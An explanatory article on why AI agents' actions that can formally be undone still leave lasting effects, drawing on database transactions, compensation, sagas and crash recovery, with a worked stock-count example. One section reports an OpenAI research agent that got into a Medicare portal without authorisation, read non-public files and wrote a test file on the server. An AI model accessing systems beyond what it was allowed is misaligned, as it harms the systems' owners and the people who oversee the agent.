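# Hidden irreversibility in AI agent actions that can nominally be undone

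## What it means to undo an agent's action

Hidden irreversibility is the lasting effect of an action that someone has formally undone. For example, an agent might enter a wrong figure in a record and then restore the original, but a customer may already have made plans around the wrong figure, or another program may have kept a copy of it. The problem is older than AI, and bookkeepers and later database designers worked out much of the theory. It matters again now that AI agents change files, records and accounts without a person approving each step.

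A rollback is any procedure meant to cancel an action that has already taken effect. Some of the older literature uses the word only for perfect reversals. Any effect of the action that remains after a rollback is called residue. How much residue a rollback leaves, if any, depends on what the action affected and on who or what has interacted with the result since.

### How an agent changes things

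An agent of this kind is a large language model connected to software that acts on its output. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. A program called the harness sends the model a context, which contains the instructions, the actions so far and their results. The model returns a tool call, which is text that names a tool to run and its arguments, such as a command to edit a file. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends.

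Tool calls act on two kinds of state. Local state is the files and running processes on the machine where the agent works, often inside a sandbox, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. Remote state, such as rows in a hosted database or entries in a calendar, is held by an outside service. The agent can read and change remote state only through the operations the service offers, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface for connecting agents to outside services.

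A single task can mix actions that are easy to undo with actions that are not. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that diagnoses a computer outage. The agent reads application logs, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them and prepares a message for the on-call staff on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading the logs changes nothing. The note is a local file that is easy to remove, but the message is harder to undo once the staff have received it.

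An operator can save a copy of local state, called a snapshot, and restore it later. Guo and colleagues' system does this for files and the memory of running processes, saving only what has changed since the previous snapshot. A remote service may offer neither snapshots nor an undo operation, so for each supported call to such a service, the system records another call that would reverse it. For a database, it saves the rows' old values in the same operation that overwrites them, so no change goes through unless the old values are saved too.

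An undo that restores one kind of state but not the other can leave the two inconsistent. Guo and colleagues describe a data-cleaning agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. If the operator restores only the local files, the report reverts to its earlier version while the database keeps every correction.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration is rollback that puts the affected state back exactly as it was. Compensation is a further action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* (Colombo and Pace, 2011) illustrates the difference with a bank transfer sent by mistake. The bank can send the money back, but even if it charges no fee, the account now shows two transfers, unlike an account that never took part.

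*The Transaction Concept*, by the database researcher Jim Gray (1981), gives the classic account of why a change can be undone only up to a point. Gray describes a transaction as a group of changes that a database treats as one, so that either all of them take effect or none does. He took the idea from contract law, where the parties negotiate and then bind themselves by a signature or a handshake. The equivalent in a database is the commit. Until then the database can abort the transaction, because it has logged the old values and can put them back. It also hides the changes from other transactions until the commit. Otherwise a second transaction could read a changed figure, act on it and commit, and the database could not then withdraw the figure cleanly.

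After a transaction commits, its effects "can only be altered by running further transactions", in Gray's words. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone corrects the error by making a new payment for the missing sum. Gray pointed out that bookkeepers had long followed the same rule. When they find an error, they annotate it and make a new entry that compensates for it. They never alter the old entry, so the books remain a complete history of the business.

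Agents, or the people who supervise them, often try to undo a change after it has been committed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a small and widely used database program. The tool commits each update before it returns a result to the agent, so when the researchers then issued SQLite's ROLLBACK command, there was no open transaction to cancel. To restore the old value, they had to save it before the update and write it back with a second update.

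Whether that second update is restoration or compensation depends on which state one counts. The row holds exactly its old value, but any log of the database's activity would show two changes. A claim of "exact" restoration is therefore almost worthless unless it specifies the state in question. For SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi specify that they compare the tables and their rows and ignore the physical layout of the file. In one of their tests, a tool creates a table with automatic numbering, and the researchers then delete it. SQLite keeps a small internal table, now empty, that it had set up to do the numbering. Hardly anyone would care about the leftover table, but because it was not there before, Waghmare and Sufi count this undo as compensation, provided that the person responsible accepts the difference.

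Compensation is sometimes a better choice than exact restoration. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a 1990 database paper, describes how to cancel one transaction while keeping the work of others that have since read its data. The database ends up in a consistent state, but that state may differ from the one it would have reached had the cancelled transaction never run. An operator who insists on exact restoration gives up the option of keeping that later work.

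### Chains of steps and their reversals

Much of what people ask agents to do takes several steps with several organisations, and Gray saw early that his own model failed in such cases. In his example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who then cancels the trip. The customer thinks of all the bookings as one transaction, but the airline treats its own booking as a complete transaction that the travel agent cannot abort unilaterally. The travel agent can instead run a compensating transaction, in this case a cancellation. Gray proposed that each completed step should leave behind the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it. If all else failed, he wrote, the compensating transaction might just send a person a message asking for help.

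Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed the idea in 1987 under the name "sagas". A saga is a chain of transactions, each paired with a compensating transaction. Each step commits as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps already completed. A booking that takes days therefore doesn't have to lock other users out of the data throughout. But other people and programs can see the result of each step before anyone knows whether the whole chain will succeed.

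Colombo and Pace describe an online bookshop that takes the ordered books out of its stock record, then packs them and charges the customer at the same time, then arranges a courier. The shop compensates for the charge with a refund, for the packing by unpacking, and for the stock reduction by raising the stock figure and emailing the customer that the order fell through. If no courier is available, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the parcel, and only then raises the stock figure. Compensations generally run in the reverse order of the original steps. The order matters here because if the unpacking fails, the books are not back on the shelf and the stock record should not include them. When a compensation itself fails, a human operator has to step in.

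The bookshop's scheme depends on a visible failure. Colombo and Pace describe a system that stores each compensation when its step completes and discards them all once the chain has succeeded. But an agent's mistaken call often returns no error. Someone may notice the wrong figure an hour later, after the system has discarded the compensations. Some formal models in their survey keep compensations after completion, as an agent's operator would want. How long to keep them depends on the detection delay, which is the time between a mistaken action and the start of its rollback, and nobody knows that delay in advance.

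### What has left the system

Compensation requires something to act on, which some effects don't provide. Gray called actions that no one can undo "real" actions, and gave cash dispensers and aeroplane wings as examples. A database can log a wing's old position, but the aircraft has already flown with the new one.

Research on crash recovery encountered the same problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers systems in which programs exchange messages and return to saved states after a failure. If the sender of a message goes back to a point before it sent the message, the receiver has to go back as well, or the combined record would show that a message arrived that no one had sent. The recovery procedure can do this inside the system because it controls both programs, but it cannot roll back the outside world.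 A printer cannot take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine cannot recover the notes it has handed out. So before the system releases any output, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem.

The difficulty is worse for agents than for the systems in the survey. Crash recovery assumes that the output was correct, and the danger is that the restarted system will contradict it. An agent can send a mistaken message while its machine is working perfectly, and faithfully restoring the state that produced the message would only bring the mistake back. In both settings, a system cannot recall what it has sent outside by restoring its own state.

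That limit gives the recovery boundary, the line around the state that a given rollback can change. Chen and colleagues use much the same boundary to define when an agent's effect commits, which is when it becomes lasting or externally visible beyond the reach of automatic rollback. For example, a file edit commits when it moves from a trial copy into the real workspace, and a message commits when the agent sends it.

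The rollback procedure determines the boundary of what can be undone, so the same action can fall inside one procedure's boundary and outside another's. Guo and colleagues compared existing tools that save and restore sandboxes, including Podman and E2B, and found that none of them covers the state of remote services. Their own system extends the boundary by recording compensations for remote calls, but only for the operations it supports. Gray illustrated the point with Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him undo his entry, but not his killing of the Minotaur.

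Owning the software on both sides does not guarantee that an action can be undone, since deleting an order from a database does not bring back a parcel already on a lorry. In the bookshop example, everything remains recoverable until the shop places the shipping order with an outside carrier. Colombo and Pace add that the order might be irreversible even if the bookshop owned the carrier's computers, because the physical process of shipping may already have begun.

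*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, found that research focuses far more on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering from errors in it. It describes rollback as the rarest capability. It also argues that outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase, should remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them, which is a precondition for compensating anyone. The survey notes that it covers selected literature, and it does not measure what companies run in practice.

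### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi, whose paper sorts agents' tool calls into five classes of reversibility, turn these limits into a test. Exact restoration requires that:

- a full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history that the actor can reach or in a copy made before the action
- the actor already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else stepping in
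- no outside party has seen, received or acted upon the changed state.

The conditions are independent. An audit log may preserve every detail of the old state without giving anyone the power to restore it. An agent that removes a person from a shared folder may know exactly which permission it removed but still need an administrator to grant it again. Someone with a complete backup and full authority to restore it still cannot undo the fact that customers have already read a price list.

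An operator can arrange for the copy and the authority before the agent acts, but whether an outsider has seen the change depends on what happens afterward. A change that was exactly restorable may therefore stop being so a few minutes later, even though nothing in the operator's own system has changed. It is also hard to say how strictly to read the word "seen". Waghmare and Sufi treat the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when someone can delete the stored message. When a change merely triggers a notification, they judge only the change. On a literal reading of their own condition, a stray email would be enough to rule out exact restoration, and they acknowledge that another reviewer could draw the line elsewhere.

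An undo command is therefore weak evidence that a tool's actions are restorable. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes to files) in Git, the version-control program most software developers use. For an ordinary commit, the undo restored everything they measured. For a commit that completed a merge of two lines of work, it restored the files and the branch's position but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. Their own list of tools had classified this commit as restorable. The result refutes the claim that this undo always works, but it can't be used to estimate how often undo commands fail, because they chose the cases to test particular claims and ran each on only two sample texts.

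Even a rollback that meets all three conditions may be a bad idea, because restoring the old state can wipe out legitimate changes others have made since. Waghmare and Sufi therefore also ask for a verified recovery path and protection for later work before an operator lets an agent act alone.

### Example – a wrong stock count

In a hypothetical case, a building supplier keeps its stock count for one product in a shared database, and an agent has permission to update the count. An online marketplace that lists the supplier's goods copies the count every five minutes.

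| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The agent wrongly adds 100 to a stock count of 40. |
| 09:20 | A colleague records a real sale of 15 units. |
| 09:30 | A salesperson, trusting the count, promises a builder 60 units. |
| 09:40 | The supplier rolls back the agent's change. |

The detection delay is forty minutes, and the supplier can change the count in the database at any time, so the action appears about as reversible as any action can be.

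The rollback can still fall short in several ways. The salesperson is a downstream consumer, a person or program that reads an action's result and may act on it, and the builder now has a promise based on the wrong count. The marketplace is also a downstream consumer, and it has its own copies outside the supplier's recovery boundary. The sale at 09:20 is intervening work, a legitimate change made between the action and its rollback, and the rollback may erase it along with the error. The agent's own record of the morning may also still include a delivery of 100 units that the database no longer shows.

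## People who have already read or relied on the result

When the supplier in the stock example corrects its count at 09:40, the database is right again, but the salesperson who read the wrong figure ten minutes earlier still remembers it. Restoring the database from a snapshot would not change that. The supplier's other options depend on how far the wrong figure has spread.

Anyone who has read a result has learned what it said, whether or not it was true. They may also have made decisions based on it, such as cancelling an order, or commitments to third parties, such as a promise or a signed contract.

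It helps to separate what people have read, decided and committed to, because different people can correct each. A correction can add to what a reader knows but can't erase what they have read. Only the person who made a decision can revisit it, and by then it may be too late to choose differently. Changing a commitment usually requires the agreement of the person who received it, much as Gray's travel agent could not abort the airline's booking alone.

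A commitment can easily remain after the person who made it has forgotten the information behind it. A salesperson who promises goods to a builder based on a stock figure may have forgotten the figure by lunchtime, but the builder will still expect the goods. Decisions are often the hardest to trace because many of them are decisions to do nothing. A purchasing manager who sees a healthy stock count and doesn't reorder leaves no record of having relied on it.

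### The builder's promise

At 09:30 the database showed 125 units: the original 40, plus the agent's mistaken 100, minus the 15 sold. Based on that figure, it was safe to promise the builder 60. But even if the rollback works as well as it can, removing the 100 and keeping the sale, the count drops to 25 and the supplier owes the builder 35 units it doesn't have.

Suppose also that the builder had asked another supplier to set aside 60 units, then called at 09:35 to turn them down, and that supplier sold them to someone else. Correcting the count five minutes later doesn't cancel the promise or restore the builder's alternative.

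The first supplier can still deliver 25 units now and the rest later, buy 35 from a competitor at whatever price it can get, or offer the builder a discount for releasing it from the promise. All of these are compensation, and how well they work depends on facts that are not in the database. For example, a discount is worth little to a builder who has a crew booked for the next morning.

Undoing the agent's edit does not remove the salesperson's promise of 60 units, which would not have been made without the edit. One could object that the salesperson caused the trouble, not the agent, because a careful salesperson would have looked at the shelf. This is partly fair, but a stock database is meant to save people the walk, and blame is a separate matter from reversibility.

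If the supplier had rolled back the edit at 09:25, the salesperson would have seen 25 and promised less. If someone had phoned the builder at 09:33, the builder would have kept the other supplier's goods on hold, and the mistake would have led only to an awkward conversation. After 09:35 it cost money. The damage rises each time somebody acts, so during those few minutes a phone call to the right person would have done more good than repairing the row.

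A silent repair may make things worse. If the salesperson looks again at 10:00 and finds 25 units, they will naturally conclude that customers bought 100 that morning, perhaps including the builder's 60. Leaving the wrong entry visible, as bookkeepers do, would at least show the salesperson that the earlier figure was an error.

### An e-mail store that explains its corrections

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses how to tell people that something they have already seen has changed. Brown and Patterson built an e-mail store with an undo facility for the staff who run it. The typical mistake it is meant to fix is a badly configured spam filter that loses good mail for hours or days while users go on reading, filing and deleting the rest. Restoring a backup would bring back the old mailboxes but lose everything that happened since.

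1. **Log.** A proxy, which is a program placed between the users and the mail server, records every request that changes a mailbox or shows a user something. It records what the user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, and not which bytes changed on the disk. It also gives each message a permanent identifier, because the mail protocol's own message numbers change as folders fill and empty.
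2. **Rewind.** The operator restores a snapshot of the whole mail server, operating system included, from before the mistake.
3. **Repair.** The operator fixes the fault. The design puts no limit on what the operator may change, on the reasoning that the worst faults are the ones nobody has seen before.
4. **Replay.** The system runs the logged requests again on the repaired server.
5. **Compare and explain.** Where a request originally showed something to a user, the system compares the new output with a record of the old. If the two differ in a way that matters, it usually puts a message in the user's mailbox that apologises, describes the change and gives the reason for it.

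Most differences don't matter. Brown and Patterson count a difference only if something the user had already seen is now missing or altered, or if a change the user made successfully the first time now fails. They ignore new messages and changes of order, which a user's mail program tends to hide anyway. If a message changes before anyone has looked at it, the repair has worked.

The replay also has to handle decisions that users based on what they saw before the repair. For example, a user may have deleted a message because of its contents, which the repair may then change. The system cannot determine why the user deleted the message, so it cancels the deletion, notifies the user and lets them decide whether to delete it again. It generally does this only for requests that destroy or overwrite something, which keeps the amount of cleanup manageable.

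Users may also have acted on an error. A user who tries to create a folder with a forbidden name sees the error and picks another name. If the repaired server would accept the original name, replaying the request would create an unwanted folder, so the log leaves such failures out. Similarly, the system does not deliver a message late once the sender has received a final notice that it could not be delivered, because the sender may have phoned instead or sent the text to someone else. To make this situation rarer, the system sends a provisional notice at once and holds back the final one, typically for four hours.

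A system like this would have handled the stock error rather well. It would rewind the count to 40, drop the agent's edit, replay the sale to reach 25, and replay the salesperson's query. The query would now return 25 instead of 125, and the salesperson would get a note about the change. But this only works if the log includes reads. Brown and Patterson log the fetching of a message because it shows the user something, whereas a log of database changes would have no entry for the 09:30 query.

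The note would reach only the salesperson, because the builder never queried the database and the promise was made by telephone. Brown and Patterson's store has the same limit, since it covers only incoming mail and what users do with it in their own mailboxes. It can cancel a deletion, but it cannot recall a reply that a user sent after reading the message, and people usually make e-mail commitments in replies. This is the output commit problem, except that the output goes to a person instead of a printer. Brown and Patterson expressly leave "unsending e-mail on the Internet" to other researchers.

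### What the e-mail store cost to run

Brown and Patterson measured how much the proxy slowed mail, using a standard benchmark set to simulate an internet provider with 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. The proxy added 484 milliseconds to the median session in which a user read mail, and 141 milliseconds to the median delivery. They considered this tolerable because people begin to find a computer sluggish at a delay of about one second, and the extra time was spread over a whole session.

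The log would take up an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, most of it copies of incoming mail. A 120-gigabyte disk could therefore hold about three and a half weeks of history for the whole provider. (The log they recorded was about twice that size, because a bug was filling it with garbage, which they subtracted.)

Recovery was slower. Rewinding the store took just under ten minutes. The storage hardware's own restore function took about eight seconds but erased all later snapshots, so an operator who used it could not have reversed the restore. Replay ran at only 1.3 times the speed of the original traffic, so half an hour of mail took about 23 minutes. At that rate, an error found after eight hours of peak traffic would need roughly six hours of replay. During recovery, new mail waits in a queue, and users can view their mailboxes but not change them.

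Those timings come from 2003 hardware, and Brown and Patterson blamed much of the slow replay on opening a new connection for every request. Lighter loads replayed many times faster. On any machine, though, the longer a problem goes undetected, the more requests there are to replay and the more people there are to write to afterwards.

### Whether a correction undoes a belief

Brown and Patterson say that a true evaluation would need human subjects, but they left that for later work. They believed that users would accept a changed mailbox if given a good enough explanation, and they pointed to mail filters that replace a suspected virus with a notice. Those filters are reasonable evidence that people tolerate such notices, but much weaker evidence about whether readers stop relying on the removed message.

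Correcting a result may not undo its influence on people who have already read it. Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for people's tendency to keep using information after they have read its correction. In a typical experiment, volunteers read an account of an event in instalments, and a later instalment withdraws an earlier detail. The experimenter then asks questions that require inferences about the event. Some volunteers still use the withdrawn detail in their answers, including some who can recall the correction when asked directly.

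A stock count should be easier to correct than a news story, because the correction supplies a replacement figure and nobody is much attached to the old one. The salesperson will probably quote 25 from then on. It is harder to correct impressions the old figure left, such as that the product is always well stocked or that there is no hurry to reorder it. The salesperson may not even connect those impressions with the old figure.

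Correcting a reader's belief doesn't undo the commitments they based on it. The salesperson may fully accept that there were only ever 25 units, but the builder is still waiting for 60. A correction helps with decisions and commitments only if it leads someone to reopen them, so it should include the wrong figure and when it was displayed. "Between 09:00 and 09:40 this count was too high by 100" gives the salesperson a reason to think about what they promised in that time, while "The count is now 25" does not.

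People also have to read the correction, because a notice left unread in an inbox doesn't change anyone's beliefs. The Australian government discovered this in September 2026, in a rather different kind of case.

### When the action was only a read

An agent can itself be the reader. Whoever runs the agent keeps the knowledge gained, even though reading doesn't change the data. Judged only by the state of the database, reading is completely reversible because there is nothing to restore.

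On 24 September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. He said it had accessed "both public and non-public files", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive and said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had reached any personal information.

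The fullest account of the agent's actions is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent read parts of the Medicare portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted any data. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* said the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

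| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reads the files. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally, after a review of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the e-mail during a daily check. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal. |
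| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach. |

Reports differ by a day on some dates, but either way nearly eight weeks passed before OpenAI noticed the access, and about four more before it told anyone in Australia. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery on 11 August. OpenAI attributed the roughly four-week delay in telling Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The government's own systems missed the access, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government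 health portal* (2026).

OpenAI sent its e-mail to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials.

Services Australia could delete the test file, which would undo that part of the agent's work. It could also close the weakness, and the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, asked for the data to be moved to the government's better-protected platform. Closing the weakness and moving the data would guard against future intruders, but none of these steps would affect the information the agent had already read.

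OpenAI could in principle delete its own copies, but its staff had already studied the incident closely enough to describe it in an e-mail, and Services Australia could not inspect OpenAI's systems to confirm that every copy was gone. Deleting the records early would also have destroyed the best evidence of what the agent had seen, which the investigators needed.

An owner can sometimes make the knowledge less useful. Services Australia can change the settings and rename the files, so that the old list is of little help to anyone. This doesn't work for the statistics, because they remain true after someone outside has read them.

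Services Australia ran the portal for 83 days without knowing about a weakness that OpenAI's agent had already used. OpenAI knew for the last four weeks of that time, and its late notice couldn't give the agency back the chance to act differently during those weeks.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact in this case "relatively minor", and on the published facts he seems to be right. Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how serious it is. If the files had contained patients' records, reading them would have been no harder to undo but would have done far more harm.

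Some of the early reassurance may have been premature. Marles also said that OpenAI's agents had apparently made normal use of three other Australian sites, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Infobae reports that the state's premier, Chris Minns, spoke of an OpenAI agent getting into a research database at the same bureau. The two men may have meant different visits. Still, an organisation can only say what an agent has read by going back through its records, and people will have relied on its first answer before it gives a second.

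Everything that followed was compensation or prevention. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information". In November the government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting of such incidents.

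Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that this had let it notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, and it gives a system's owner time to fix a weakness before someone else finds it. But the tabled documents place the whole breach at around four to five in the morning, so a warning two days later would still have come after the agent had read the Medicare files.

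## Legitimate work lost when an earlier state is restored

The agent in the Medicare case changed almost nothing, so there was little to restore. When an agent does change something, its owner can often restore the earlier state, but this may also remove work that other people have done since.

An operator can try to undo a mistake by restoring the system to its state before the mistake, or by removing only the mistake from the current system. Both have the same result if nothing else has changed since the mistake. But if someone has done other work since then, restoring the earlier state deletes that work, and removing only the mistake requires more information than a snapshot contains.

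### The arithmetic of the stock count

The building supplier's count was 40 before the agent wrongly added 100. A colleague then recorded a sale of 15, which left 125 in the database and 25 on the shelf. The table compares several ways to undo the agent's mistake, first in this case and then in a variant where the agent doubles the count.

| Agent's mistake | Count after the mistake | Count after the sale | Undo step | Result |
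|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 100 | 140 | 125 | Write back 40 | 40 (wrong) |
| Adds 100 | 140 | 125 | Subtract 100 | 25 (right) |
| Doubles the count | 80 | 65 | Write back 40 | 40 (wrong) |
| Doubles the count | 80 | 65 | Halve the count | 32.5 (wrong) |
| Doubles the count | 80 | 65 | Subtract 40 | 25 (right) |

Restoring the snapshot changes the count from 125 to 40, but the correct count is now 25, so an error of 100 becomes an error of 15. The smaller error is harder to catch. A count of 125 looks odd to anyone who has seen the shelf, but 40 looks plausible because it was correct at nine o'clock, and the restored table has no record of the sale.

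Subtracting 100 undoes the addition of 100 even after a sale, because the sale takes 15 off the count either way. Halving doesn't undo a doubling after a sale, because it also halves the sale. The doubling took the count from 40 to 80 and the sale brought it down to 65, so halving gives 32.5 instead of 25. The supplier should instead subtract 40, the amount the doubling added. It needs a log of that amount, because nobody can work it out from the instruction "double the count" and a current figure of 65.

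Logging the size of each change doesn't always help, though. Suppose the colleague's entry at 09:20 changed the units from boxes to single items, with 12 items in a box. The 140 boxes become 1,680 items. Subtracting 100 leaves 1,580, but the right figure is 480. Whether an undo step works therefore depends on the later changes as well as the mistake.

### When the order makes no difference

Let *s* be the state before the mistake, M the mistake, L the later work and U the undo step. Running U immediately after M would reverse the mistake, so U(M(*s*)) = *s*. But U runs after L, so the system ends up in the state U(L(M(*s*))).

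The supplier wants L(*s*), the state in which the later work happened and the mistake did not. Since *s* equals U(M(*s*)), this is the same as L(U(M(*s*))). The undo therefore succeeds exactly when

U(L(M(*s*))) = L(U(M(*s*))).

Undoing the mistake after the later work must give the same result as undoing it before that work. This only has to hold for the state that the mistake produced, but an operator rarely knows that state in advance. The operator will therefore want an undo step that commutes with the later work in every state, meaning that the order of the two never changes the result.

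Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Subtracting 100 commutes with subtracting 15, but halving does not, because starting from 80, halving first gives 25 and subtracting first gives 32.5. Restoring a snapshot that recorded a count of 40 sets the count to 40 whatever it was before, so it commutes only with later work that would leave a count of 40 unchanged, which rules out any sale.

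The derivation assumes that people would have done the same later work without the mistake. That is reasonable for a sale of 15 units when there were 40 on the shelf, but false for the promise of 60 units to the builder, which the salesperson made only because the count was wrong.

### Sound compensation

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz formalized this condition in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. In their model, a compensating transaction CT cancels a transaction T after other transactions have read T's results. The set dep(T) contains the transactions that depend on T. A transaction depends on T if it reads a data item after T has updated it, provided that T has not aborted by then and no other surviving update has replaced T's value. The colleague's sale is in dep(T) because the database had to read 140 to calculate 125.

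They place three constraints on a compensating transaction:

- If nothing else has touched a data item between T and CT, the two must cancel out and leave the item as it was. When no transaction depends on T, compensation is therefore an ordinary undo.
- Other transactions must see the database either before the compensation or after it, never halfway through.
- If the dependent transactions have made some condition true, CT must keep it true, as long as the condition also held at the start and undoing T does not itself break it. The programmer who writes CT has to make sure of this.

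Their test of whether a compensation is sound compares two histories that start from the same state S. History X contains T, the dependent transactions and CT. History Y contains only the dependent transactions, as if T had never run. The compensation is sound if some such Y ends in the same state as X, that is, if X(S) = Y(S). In the stock example, the count starts at 40. X adds 100, subtracts 15 and subtracts 100, while Y only subtracts 15, so both end at 25.

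Korth and his co-authors prove that undoing a transaction T with a compensating transaction CT gives the same result as if T had never run, if every operation of the transactions that depend on T commutes with every operation of CT. One can then reorder the operations so that CT comes straight after T and cancels it. In one of their examples, T adds 2 to a number *a*, a dependent transaction adds *b*, and CT subtracts 2. The result is *a* + *b*, the same as without T.

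They note that the absence of an "if" in the dependent transaction matters here. Another of their examples shows why. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. T reserves the last five seats. A request for three seats then fails, bringing rejections to 11. When CT cancels T's reservation, the flight is back to 95 reserved seats, but with 11 rejections. Without T, the request would have succeeded, leaving 98 reserved seats and 10 rejections.

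This compensation is unsound, but Korth and colleagues consider it intuitively acceptable. It probably is acceptable to the airline, which has a consistent database and five seats to sell, but it may not be to the people who wanted the three seats. CT subtracted correctly, but T had already caused the intervening program to take a different path. Compensation is likewise unsound in the case of the promise to the builder, even though the final count is correct.

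For such cases the paper defines weaker forms of soundness, in which the final state only has to share chosen properties with the state that would have existed without T. For example, an airline might require that reservations never exceed seats. Even the theorems for these weaker forms require conditions that the paper calls "quite severe", and it concedes that many transactions in practical systems don't meet them. It recommends showing unfinished results only to transactions that meet these conditions. This is hard to do with an agent, because its operator can rarely choose who reads a shared record.

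### Later edits to a shared file

The 1990 paper also gives a general-purpose rule for each data item. If only T changed the item, it returns to its old value. If only the dependent transactions changed it, it keeps its current value. If both did, the result should reflect only the dependent transactions' changes. The first two cases are easy to automate, but the third is hard because it requires some knowledge of what the changes mean.

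The same three cases arise in text files. Waghmare and Sufi made four versions of a test file with different characters and line endings, and tested each in four scenarios under three recovery policies, giving 48 observations. The first policy writes back the whole saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third is a standard three-way merge, which compares two versions of a file with a common ancestor. To undo an edit, a merge can treat the agent's version as the ancestor and compare it with the saved original and the current file. Where only one of them differs from the ancestor, the merge uses that one. Where both differ in the same place, the merge cannot determine which to keep.

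| Scenario | Write back the whole file | Write back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit in a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers to a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit on the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers to a person | Defers to a person |
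| No saved copy available | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs | Agent's edit never runs |

Writing back the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one. The more cautious policy kept the later edit in all eight but never removed the agent's edit. The merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. All four files behaved identically in every cell, and the bottom row involves no recovery. The evidence is therefore closer to ten distinct results than to 48.

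A merge that reports no conflict can still be wrong. Suppose an agent writes an incorrect delivery date in the second paragraph of a plan, and a colleague uses it to schedule a crew in the fifth. The edits don't overlap, so a merge that undoes the agent's edit removes the date and keeps the schedule. Korth and his co-authors describe the same weakness in their own rule, which restores the item that the undone transaction changed but leaves in place whatever a dependent transaction wrote elsewhere after reading that item.

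### Databases and Git

Waghmare and Sufi's database tests show that comparing a database with its starting state can be a misleading way to check an undo. In one test, a tool creates a table in SQLite and a colleague then adds a row to it. The obvious way to undo the tool's action is to drop the table, which deletes it and everything in it. In both trials, this returned the database exactly to its starting state and destroyed the colleague's row. In an automatic before-and-after comparison, this would have passed as a perfect restoration.

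In another test, the tool changed one row and a colleague changed a different one. The researchers restored the old value in the first row and kept the colleague's change, which is the best possible outcome. But the same check would have reported a failure, because the database no longer matched its starting state. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test should measure separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later work is still there.

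They also made the reverse update conditional on the row still holding the value that the agent wrote. If a colleague had since changed the row, the update matched no rows and the colleague's value survived. For the stock count, the equivalent instruction is "set the count to 40 if it is still 140". At 09:40 the count is 125, so the instruction does nothing. The sale stays in the count, but the count is still 100 too high.

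Guo and colleagues' rollback system doesn't need such a condition, because they assume that nobody else can affect the part of a remote service that the agent reads and changes. On rollback, the system writes back the saved row values, from the agent's last call to its first. This design is sensible for an agent with its own copy of a database. In the supplier's shared database, where the assumption doesn't hold, the same procedure would write back 40 and lose the sale.

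Git's documented undo for a commit can also remove the wrong commit, because it moves the branch back by one from its newest commit. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a contributor had committed after the agent, so the undo took the contributor's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so a careful person could commit it again. When a guard first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest, it stopped the undo, and both commits stayed on the branch.

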